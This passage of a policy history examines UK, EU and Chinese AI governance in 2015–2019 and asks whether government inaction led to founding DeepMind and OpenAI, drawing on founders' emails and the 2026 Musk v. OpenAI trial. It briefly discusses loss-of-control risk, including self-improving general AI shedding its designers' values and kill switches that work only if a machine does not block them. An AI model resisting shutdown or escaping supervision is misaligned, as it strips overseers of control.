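
### The new bodies and their remits

The government presented its new institutions as part of an industrial strategy, published in November 2017, which made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". In May 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced the first AI "mission", which was to use data and AI to transform the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030. The table is based mainly on the descriptions in the government's reply to the Lords, and its last column is a judgement about each purpose.

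| Body or programme | What it was for | Where general AI might have fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | National research institute for data science | In the ethical work it had offered to lead |
| AI sector deal | Investment, skills, infrastructure and help for businesses that adopt AI | Nowhere obvious |
| Office for Artificial Intelligence | Getting AI into use across the economy and opening up public data | Nowhere obvious |
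| AI Council | An industry body to consider matters such as how companies tell customers about AI | In advice from members who knew what laboratories were building |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Matching the governance of data-driven technology to public concerns, and giving businesses clarity | In research on "the nature and impacts of data and AI" |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came closest, because it could commission research and its subject was broad enough to include loss of control if its leaders had wanted to study it. But the government described the centre's work in terms of personal data, public confidence and certainty for business, which gave it plenty to do without general AI.

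The bodies also took time to set up. In a House of Lords debate in November 2018, recorded in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), a minister said that the government had announced who would chair the AI Council but had not yet set it up. No institution was described as having the task of dealing with advanced AI risk, so the United Kingdom had standing bodies for AI but remained inactive on that risk in the sense used for the United States.

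### Why growth and ethics came first

Britain had DeepMind and two leading centres on existential risk but made little official use of them. The evidence that MPs collected suggests several reasons, including fear of falling behind. Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told them that suppliers had shipped 75,000 robots in China in 2015 and 2,400 in Britain. The prime minister's science council had calculated in 2015 that 80 per cent of the money for British research on robotics and autonomous systems came from the European Union. After the June 2016 vote to leave the EU, ministers had to consider who would fund that research.

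The ethical problems were just as immediate. During the inquiry, newspapers were reporting that DeepMind had gained access to NHS patients' records, and were asking whether the patients had consented. Jennings contrasted Warnock's careful work with the handling of genetically modified crops, where nobody had engaged the public early enough. Ministers who remembered that dispute had good reason to deal with privacy and bias before they lost people's trust.

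DeepMind's presence also gave the government less knowledge of advanced AI than one might expect. The MPs cited the company's evidence on skills, autonomous weapons and its own ethics board, and noted that its Go program could not yet do anything else. According to Silicon UK's *MPs Say Government Must Consider The Impact Of AI*, the committee insisted that alliances between technology companies did not "absolve the government of its responsibilities". But expertise on general AI stayed largely with the laboratories. As late as January 2026, in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Lord Tarassenko took his definition of superintelligence from a Google DeepMind paper.

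Ministers were slow to organise even the work they favoured, so their neglect of superintelligence, a remote danger, is not evidence that they carefully weighed it against growth and chose growth. In March 2015 the government promised a leadership council for robotics and autonomous systems, one of the "Eight Great Technologies" in which it hoped Britain would lead the world. By October 2016 it had not set one up. Rob Buckingham, who had helped to write the strategy, blamed a change of government and "a slight change of direction".

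The government's choice can still be defended. Buckingham warned MPs that too much red tape at the wrong time could stop driverless cars from developing and prevent people from learning what the real problems were. The trade association techUK made the same argument about AI more broadly. The worried researchers asked only for research, monitoring and a commission, not strict rules. A government that first hires people who understand AI and gives them experience regulating it in hospitals and cars will also be better prepared for general AI.

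As in the United States, this defence justifies the lack of regulation better than it justifies the failure to assign anyone to follow progress towards general AI. That job was left by default to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was poorly suited to it because the office's purpose was to spread the technology. An official there who thought some AI should spread more slowly would have been arguing against the office's mission.

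## The European Union and China

The European Parliament adopted a resolution in February 2017 that mentioned the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect. Five months later, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Over the next two years, expert bodies in Brussels and Beijing, none of which could pass laws, wrote about general AI more directly than either text had.

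### The Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is mostly about who should pay when a robot causes harm. Members adopted it on 16 February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. Superintelligence comes up in only one recital, an introductory clause that gives reasons for the resolution. It mentions the possibility that AI "could surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term.

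The first version of the recital, in a draft report before the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in May 2016, was far more alarming. It said that machines could become cleverer than people "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, they might lose the capacity to control their own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". In October, a committee amendment recorded on the monitoring website Parltrack proposed slightly softer wording, in which the danger would arise "at some future point" if nobody monitored AI closely. The adopted recital omits both the timescale and the danger. It mentions only the possibility of machines cleverer than people, which is not in itself a reason to worry because it might be good news.

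Members still considered it essential for people to have control over intelligent machines "at all times". They asked the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the member states to encourage research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI, and to start a public dialogue as soon as possible. They also thought it must always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that people can understand. Deep learning systems could not meet this requirement then, or fourteen months later when the House of Lords committee made a similar demand.

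Parliament's most ambitious request was for a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Members wanted it to have a proper budget and a staff of regulators and outside experts, who would monitor uses of robots and recommend new rules. The Commission and, if created, the agency would report to Parliament every year. As proposed, the agency was stronger than the advisory committee in the American FUTURE of AI Act.

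The agency might not have paid much attention to general AI, though. Members wanted it for "robotics-based applications", such as transport. They also proposed a register of advanced robots, but their definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which would exclude a program that could do any intellectual job from a data centre. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had left the same gap by exempting systems for cyberspace.

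Members also limited the law they requested to legal questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", that is, until 2027 or 2032. The recital placed superhuman AI in the long term, so the law's drafters could reasonably have ignored it.

The resolution was much more detailed on liability. Under existing rules, a victim could recover damages if the harm came from a manufacturing defect, or from someone who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience might cause harm that fits neither description. Members therefore asked the Commission to compare two approaches. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only the damage and that the robot caused it. Under what they called risk management, whoever was best placed to reduce the risk has to pay, even if they were not careless. Members also suggested compulsory insurance, with a fund for uninsured cases,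 and proposed that the Commission consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons".

Either approach would give developers a reason to be careful, but it would have the same limit as Britain's insurance plan for driverless cars. A developer that caused a catastrophe would lose little more than one that went bankrupt over a smaller harm, so liability would do too little to deter the catastrophes that worried Bostrom and Russell.

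An annex came closer to their concerns. Under its voluntary code, robotics engineers should make robots' actions reversible where possible, so that a user can undo a mistake and return to a safe stage of the work. A model licence for designers adds "kill switches" and requires a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before anyone tests a robot in a real environment. These are sensible engineering practices, but they depend on the machine not preventing people from using the switch.

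### The Commission's answer

The European Parliament cannot normally propose EU laws. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to ask the Commission for a proposal, which the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) described the resolution as a formal request of this kind for civil law rules on robotics and AI. The vote created no agency, released no money and placed no duty on any company.

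The Commission replied on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, it announced initiatives that would affect the rules on product liability and product safety, develop certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and fund research. It did not set up the agency in the 2010s.

Members had made this choice easy for the Commission. They had written that it was appropriate to start with civil liability, that the EU should proceed gradually, and that the new rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics". Taken literally, the last condition rules out any limit on how people develop AI. Members also feared that Europe would have to accept other countries' standards if it was slow to write its own. That was a reason to regulate products soon, but not a reason to regulate laboratories.

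### The expert group's draft and final guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the draft received more than 500 comments and the final version is dated 8 April 2019. Neither version was binding.

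The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists five "critical concerns". Four are about technology that already existed or was in development: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, state scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth is "potential longer-term concerns", which a note describes as "highly controversial". According to another note, the group's members had not agreed on how worrying any of the five was.

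The group gave three examples of longer-term concerns:

- artificial consciousness, which could create a great deal of suffering in machines;
- artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach moral judgements of their own and act on them;
- general AI that improves itself recursively without supervision.

According to a footnote, general AI of this kind might lose the values its designers had carefully given it. The 2016 US research plan had requested mathematical proofs to address this problem. The group thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm, and wanted to "invest resources" in reducing the uncertainty about them.

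The group's reasoning has a weakness. It called these events possible "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that scientific methods cannot compute their probability. By that definition, nobody had grounds to say that the probability was very low, although the group could still argue that it was worth paying to find out more.

The final version was more cautious on every point.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
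|---|---|---|
| Examples of long-term concerns | In the main text, with a footnote on the dangers of each | In one footnote, which adds that many people find them unrealistic |
| What to do about them | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | Assess the subject regularly |
| Uses of AI that might be unacceptable | "Critical concerns", on which members disagreed | Concerns and tensions to weigh case by case, although some rights, such as human dignity, stay absolute |

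The second row matters most for policy. On the commitment scale used for the other governments, the group moved from funding research to monitoring.

### Metzinger's account and the other side

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, described its work to two journalists. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the group first assigned him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and proposed lines against research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated face recognition and covert AI systems. Industry representatives then pressed successfully for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. The public draft already used the heading "critical concerns", so some of the softening happened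 early.

Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members of the expert group from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and 26, half the group, when they included lobbying associations. Only four members were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the words "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

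The long-term section had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed in. Both were academics, so this cut should not be attributed to companies protecting their products. A short paragraph and the footnote survived, although the journalists write that the section disappeared completely.

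In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) complained that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. In an op-ed the next month, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject. He used the term "ethics washing" for the practice of companies joining an ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him with some passages that the group did not keep. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment.

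These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and their opponents had respectable reasons. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that people should worry about how they used the machines they had. Someone who thinks this will see a paragraph on machine consciousness as a distraction in a handbook for companies, and perhaps as an embarrassment that would put readers off the rest of the text. Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely, but disagreed with Floridi about whether the text should cover them anyway.

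There is also a case against including red lines in this document. Some uses that Metzinger wanted to forbid can be beneficial. The draft mentions identifying people to detect fraud or terrorist financing, and the possibility that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. A voluntary code also cannot forbid anything, so a member could have opposed red lines in the guidelines while supporting a legal ban. Digitaleurope, however, saw little need for stricter laws either. Metzinger wanted rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", and Pachl agreed that voluntary guidelines were far too little.

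Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations on regulation, which were due by June 2019. The group had paused its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the ethics guidelines in time. This fits Metzinger's complaint that talk about ethics delays legislation, although here a tight deadline explains the delay without anyone having planned it.

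### China's plan of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan drew attention in Washington mainly for its targets.

| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
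| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council's plan also set a timetable for governance. China was to have a first set of laws, ethical norms and policies on AI by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control its safety, and a more complete system by 2030. No comparable American text of the period included dates for legislation. In the plan, the State Council acknowledged that AI could disrupt employment, challenge law and social ethics, and invade privacy. It called for early prevention of risks, a mechanism for monitoring and warning, and research on possible harms, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

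The word "controllable" is broader in Chinese policy than an English reader may assume, and does not refer only to whether people can stop a superintelligence. *Anquan*, the word for safety, also means security, and officials often call a technology secure and controllable when the country does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. The Pentagon's directive was similarly ambiguous, since "loss of control" there mostly meant losing control to an enemy. The State Council told officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. Social ethics could include human extinction, but the State Council did not explicitly include it.

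The plan's long-term research agenda focused on building more capable AI, including brain-inspired computing, machines that learn with less human help, and systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Like the American research plan, it did not require progress on safety before work on more general machines could proceed. The State Council can direct ministries and provinces more forcefully than the US National Science and Technology Council could direct agencies, so its emphasis on growth had more effect.

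### Two sets of Chinese principles in 2019

Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that the United States and China had nothing comparable to the European guidelines. Within ten weeks, two Chinese bodies had published AI principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May with the backing of Peking University, Tsinghua University, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. On 17 June a national expert committee on AI governance, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up that year, published eight governance principles.

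The Beijing text is much more explicit about advanced AI. The last of its fifteen principles, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence. Another calls for international cooperation to avoid a malicious AI race, which is hard to reconcile with China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The text's sponsors included companies and institutes that expected to benefit from that plan.

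The national committee was vaguer and did not use the terms "general AI" or "superintelligence". Under its last principle, "agile governance", it called for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. The committee also called for systems that people can understand, audit and trace, and that resist interference, under its principle on safety and control.

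The two texts had different official standing. The committee advised a ministry, and its principles, though not law, show what the state was willing to have said in its name. The academy spoke for researchers and companies. The distinction is less sharp than it would be in Europe, because the ministry and the Beijing city government had supported the academy's founding in 2018. Officials evidently did not mind a state-backed institute discussing superintelligence, which is a weaker commitment than adopting the subject as policy.

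### Who named the risk and who could act on it

In both the European Union and China, the bodies with the least power described the danger most clearly. The Beijing academy named superintelligence, and the European expert group wrote about self-improving general AI in a non-binding draft. The State Council, which could have ordered research on loss of control, wrote about industrial output instead. The European Parliament's document followed the same pattern, as its warning about the survival of the species was removed before the final vote.

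Metzinger's explanation, that companies use ethics to hold off legislation, accounts well for the missing red lines. It accounts less well for the omission of long-term risks, since two ethicists opposed including them, and it fits China poorly because the government there could impose rules on companies whenever it chose. A simpler explanation, which covers more of the cases, is that a text many people have to approve can contain only what they all accept. Few politicians, executives or ethicists in 2017 or 2019 accepted that general AI was close enough to matter. The open letter of January 2015 had collected thousands of signatures because it was mild enough for all the signatories to accept.

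Institutions and money went to the subjects on which people agreed. The Parliament asked for an agency with a budget and did not get it. The Commission's group had a limited task and no funds to distribute. China's governance committee was a continuing body, but it covered AI in general, and the 2017 plan included no budget for research on losing control of AI. The EU and China were therefore also inactive on advanced AI risk by the definition used for the United States and Britain. The closest exception was in Beijing, where the academy opened a research centre for AI ethics and safety in 2019 under Yi Zeng, a scientist who had worked on its principles. He and his colleagues could study superintelligence, but they had no authority over the companies that had endorsed the principles.

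## Whether government inaction shaped the founding of private AI labs

The claim that government inaction led to private AI laboratories can mean either that the founders might never have started them if governments had acted on advanced AI risk, or that they might have started them with different owners, aims or sources of funding. A private AI laboratory here is a privately funded organisation whose stated aim is to build general AI. DeepMind and OpenAI were the leading examples in the 2010s.

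The United States, Britain, the European Union and China were all inactive on advanced AI risk, but it is harder to show that their inaction led to the founding of private AI labs. Almost every new industry grows without governments doing anything in particular about it, and founders usually have other reasons to start a company. If inaction was the cause, there should be signs of it in the timing of the founders' decisions, the people they approached and what they wrote to one another at the time.

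### DeepMind and its sale to Google

DeepMind began too early to be a response to failed appeals to government. Demis Hassabis and his partners founded it in London in 2010. AAAI's sceptical panel had met in 2009 but asked nothing of any government, and Altman called for regulation in 2015. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, places DeepMind among several companies founded to commercialise research breakthroughs.

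Hassabis is unlikely to have founded DeepMind because regulation was missing, and what he said about the danger of AI gives little support to the idea that he would have joined a public programme if one had existed. According to Isaacson, Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory after they met at a conference in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to the list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. Hassabis was therefore building advanced AI while warning people about it, and he later said it was much too early to think about regulation.

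DeepMind matters more to the claim as a cause of OpenAI's founding. Musk described the company to his friend Larry Page of Google, and the two argued about whether AI could make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page thought that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution. At the end of 2013, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and a friend, Luke Nosek, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During an hour-long video call that the two of them held with Hassabis, Musk said that Page should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

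Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, with Hassabis and Eric Schmidt of Google among those present, and Musk decided it was worthless. Isaacson presents the failure of this private promise as the reason Musk began holding dinners on AI safety and ways to counter Google, and mentions the meeting with Obama only later in his account.

A government could have influenced the founding of private AI labs without any policy on superintelligence. If a competition authority had blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind, Google would not have owned the laboratory that worried Musk most. Isaacson describes a private attempt to stop the deal but no appeal to a regulator.

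### What the founders wrote in 2015

The argument that failed appeals to government led to the founding of OpenAI rests mainly on the order of events in Isaacson's account. Musk warned Obama, concluded that the president would not do anything, and "then turned to Sam Altman", with whom he had founded the lab by December. Founding a lab would have been a natural next step for someone who feared for the human species and had just lost hope in the government.

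Emails between Sam Altman and Elon Musk show a different order of events. Altman approached Musk on 25 May 2015 with the idea for what became OpenAI. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. Neither mentioned Obama or any other official.

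Altman had published his call for regulation less than three months before the email. No government could reasonably have considered and refused it in that time, and nothing in the email suggests he was waiting for an answer. His pessimism about stopping AI might include a low opinion of governments, but in March he had proposed regulating the development of superintelligence, not preventing it.

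Altman's plan of 24 June is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the laboratory replaced regulation. He wanted to start with seven to ten people and create the first general AI, which he would use for "individual empowerment". A foundation would own the technology. In unclear cases, five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In the same message, Altman postponed the regulation letter, so he expected to have both the laboratory and regulation, with the laboratory first.

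In November Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. This resembles private regulation. A founder might well propose such a rule after giving up on a public regulator or while expecting one to arrive later, and Altman did not say which view he held.

The founders' later explanations often differ from what they wrote at the time.

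| Question | At the time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Why start a laboratory? | Altman, May 2015: it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. | Musk, 2026: Page had insulted him for siding with humans. Altman, 2026: partly because no one person should control general AI. |
| Who made the approach? | Altman wrote to Musk with the idea. | Isaacson, 2023: Musk turned to Altman after he had seen Obama. |
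| How open should it be? | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, January 2016: less open as general AI gets closer. Musk agreed. | Musk to Isaacson, 2023: like Linux, the free operating system, with nobody in control. |
| Should it seek profit? | Musk, November 2015: an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. | Musk, 2026: the people who build general AI should not have to make financial returns. |

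The emails are an incomplete record, since Musk and Altman also met and spoke by phone, and Musk may have told Altman about Obama over dinner. But the explanation that failed appeals to government led to the lab's founding depends on one man's recollection, while Altman's wish to get ahead of Google appears in the emails from the first message.

### Rivalry with Google

Musk testified on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015, but Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013.

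If Page made the insulting remark in 2013, Musk waited about two years before he helped to found a laboratory, so the sale of DeepMind and the useless safety council probably mattered more. Musk is unlikely to have invented the quarrel for the trial, because Isaacson published his account of it in 2023, before the lawsuit, although an insult is easier to explain to a jury than the ownership of laboratories.

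Elon Musk's private messages from 2016 are more convincing because he had no lawsuit to win when he wrote them. In February he wrote to Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." In April, when a journalist asked for his reaction to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, he told his chief of staff that no one company or person should control AI, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

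Sutskever and Brockman shared the fear. In September 2017 they told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", that Hassabis might create one, and that Musk's terms for a new company would let him do the same.

Musk and OpenAI disagreed about almost everything at the trial, but they agreed on Google's role in OpenAI's founding. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, write that the evidence showed this role, as the founders tried to overtake Google, which then led the field. This account helped both sides, since Musk could present himself as a defender of humanity and OpenAI could explain why it had needed so much money. The emails support the account regardless of those interests.

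Rivalry also explains later events. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a February 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Achiam understood that Musk wanted to build general AI very fast because he worried somebody else would get it and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told Musk that such a race was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Musk was now reasoning about OpenAI much as Altman had reasoned about Google, and he founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

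Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy with a message urging him never to stop being one "for safety". Amodei later founded Anthropic with six other former OpenAI leaders. The trophy shows that he shared Achiam's worry about racing, but it is not evidence of why the seven left.

If each founder starts a laboratory because he doesn't trust the previous one, the number of laboratories can keep growing unless a government makes the existing ones trustworthy or prevents new ones. Strict public supervision of Google in 2014 might have reassured Musk, but he might also have distrusted the supervisors.

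### Money, computers and people

The leading work on AI was likely to happen in companies, because companies could pay for it. In 2015, their advantage was mainly in hiring. On the morning of OpenAI's announcement, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Greg Brockman's notes from two months later, OpenAI paid its founding team salaries of $275,000 plus a small amount of Y Combinator stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of the researchers about $1.25 million a year.

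Computing power became the main problem somewhat later. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. By July 2017 he thought hardware set the limit on what researchers could discover. The emails OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit include his estimates of how many graphics processors each laboratory had.

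| Laboratory | Graphics processors, mid-2017 |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| OpenAI | 600, with a target of 5,000 |

Google Brain thus had more than 160 times as many as OpenAI. These figures were a competitor's guesses in a message asking for money, so Sutskever had a reason to emphasise the gap. But OpenAI would still be far behind even if the guesses were badly wrong.

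Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla, gave Musk further figures in January 2018. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding computing. That was almost a quarter of what the US government spent on all unclassified AI research in 2015, and about ten times what Musk was giving OpenAI each year. Musk contributed roughly $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). At one leading deep learning conference, Google had 83 papers, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each.

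This explanation helps show why advanced AI research took place in private hands. It requires only that companies had far more money than universities, not that anyone made an appeal and was refused. It does less to explain why anyone would found OpenAI, because a researcher who mainly wanted pay and processors would have had reason to stay at Google. Musk acknowledged that OpenAI was at a disadvantage in his message to the new staff on 11 December 2015, writing that better-known organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

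OpenAI changed its structure because it was short of money. In March 2019 it announced a company, controlled by the original non-profit, that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times what they had put in. In the draft announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit.

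### Control and personal gain

A cynic would say that the founders wanted to own the most valuable technology in history and used safety to make that goal sound attractive. The mission certainly helped them, because it gave researchers who turned down a million dollars a year something to believe in. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool.

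At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited a private journal in which Brockman had written that he might gain as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. Altman testified that Musk had initially suggested taking 90 per cent of the shares in such a company. When the other founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps it should pass to his children.

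OpenAI's lawyers used this to argue that Musk had accepted profit as long as he was in charge. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he registered a company in September 2017 to serve as OpenAI's for-profit form. According to Axios, OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, suggested over hours of questioning that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else had control. Musk acknowledged that xAI was run for profit. Achiam, whose testimony also hurt Musk, had a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million.

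Most of this evidence dates from 2017 or later, when the founders had begun to discuss shares, so it is a poor guide to what they wanted in 2015. That year they chose a non-profit, which could not distribute profits to anyone. Musk's donations bought him no stock, though, as Savitt pointed out, they may have brought him a tax deduction. But the original plan was not purely charitable. In his first email, Altman promised staff "startup-like compensation", and in June he planned to give them shares in Y Combinator, whose value would not depend on what they built.

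The self-interest explanation is also hard to refute, because a founder who wants power may act exactly like one who fears what others will do with it. Musk may well have had both motives, and neither depended on a government failing first.

### What the trial did and did not settle

The trial in Oakland produced hundreds of pages of emails, messages and notes, but no ruling on why anyone founded OpenAI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity" by building a business on his donations. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case the same day, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

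California law allows three years for a claim about a charitable trust and two years for a claim of unjust enrichment. Musk sued in 2024. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk testified that he had believed Altman's reassurances until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. This was harder to accept because he had complained in a September 2017 email that he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He told the court almost the same thing nine years later.

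The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not rule on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the non-profit's mission, and it did not need to decide whether Musk's fear of Google was sincere or whether Obama had disappointed him. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue was a question of fact. The appeal that International Business Times described as under way that summer was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

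### Whether the founders asked for public money

The 2015 emails between OpenAI's founders contain no request for public money. The claim that government inaction shaped the lab's founding would be much stronger if the founders had asked and officials had refused. When Brockman suggested announcing $100 million in funding, Musk said the figure should be $1 billion, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide, so the lab had no immediate need for a federal grant.

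In 2016 Ian Goodfellow's submission to the White House asked for public support for safety research in general. By 2017 some of the founders were thinking about the government as a partner. On 21 July Brockman sent Musk a three-stage path:

1. a non-profit for AI research until the end of 2017;
2. a profit-making company for research and hardware from 2018;
3. a "government project", with two question marks in place of a date.

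Brockman expected to need private investors before the government came in, so the turn to profit was already planned and did not depend on a refusal from officials.

Altman reportedly asked US intelligence officials directly for billions of dollars the same year. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeats a New Yorker account that he told them China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed the money to keep up. The agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch".

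The New Yorker also described a stranger idea, summarised in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. After policy adviser Page Hedley presented ways to avoid an international arms race, Brockman reportedly proposed making money by playing world powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would find it dangerous not to pay. OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed ideas at a high level. Clark later moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his account too.

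If the report about Altman is accurate, it is the best support for the weaker version of the claim. If the American government had paid OpenAI billions in 2017, the company might have become a public contractor, leaving less room for Microsoft, which began investing in 2019. But that money would have paid for building general AI faster than China, so it would not have ended inaction on advanced AI risk. The sum was also more than the government had spent on all its unclassified AI research in 2015. Officials who turned down such a request were being careful with public money, because the case for it rested on an unproven Chinese programme.

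In January 2018, OpenAI considered selling a cryptocurrency to pay for its computers, before it settled on investment with capped returns. Altman returned to the idea of public funding years later, when the company was rich. At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, he said that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", according to *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023). He was talking about improving public services such as health care, and he did not suggest that such an effort could have replaced OpenAI.

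### Whether private laboratories let governments wait

The founding of private labs may also have contributed to government inaction. An official who sees that rich and able people are already working on AI safety has less reason to spend public money on it. Ryan Hagemann cited OpenAI to make this argument in his 2016 submission to the White House, and Brockman told Congress in 2018 that the United States needed no new agency for AI. In Britain, most expertise on general AI stayed inside DeepMind, so ministers could hardly judge the subject without the company's help.

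Private experts influenced official policy most clearly through their forecasts. The National Science and Technology Council relied on these forecasts when it judged that general AI was decades away. It did not argue that OpenAI or DeepMind had made public action unnecessary.

Governments were inactive before DeepMind existed, so private laboratories cannot have caused the inaction and can at most have prolonged it. No official document of the decade gives private laboratories as the reason for doing nothing, though officials might have been reluctant to write that down.

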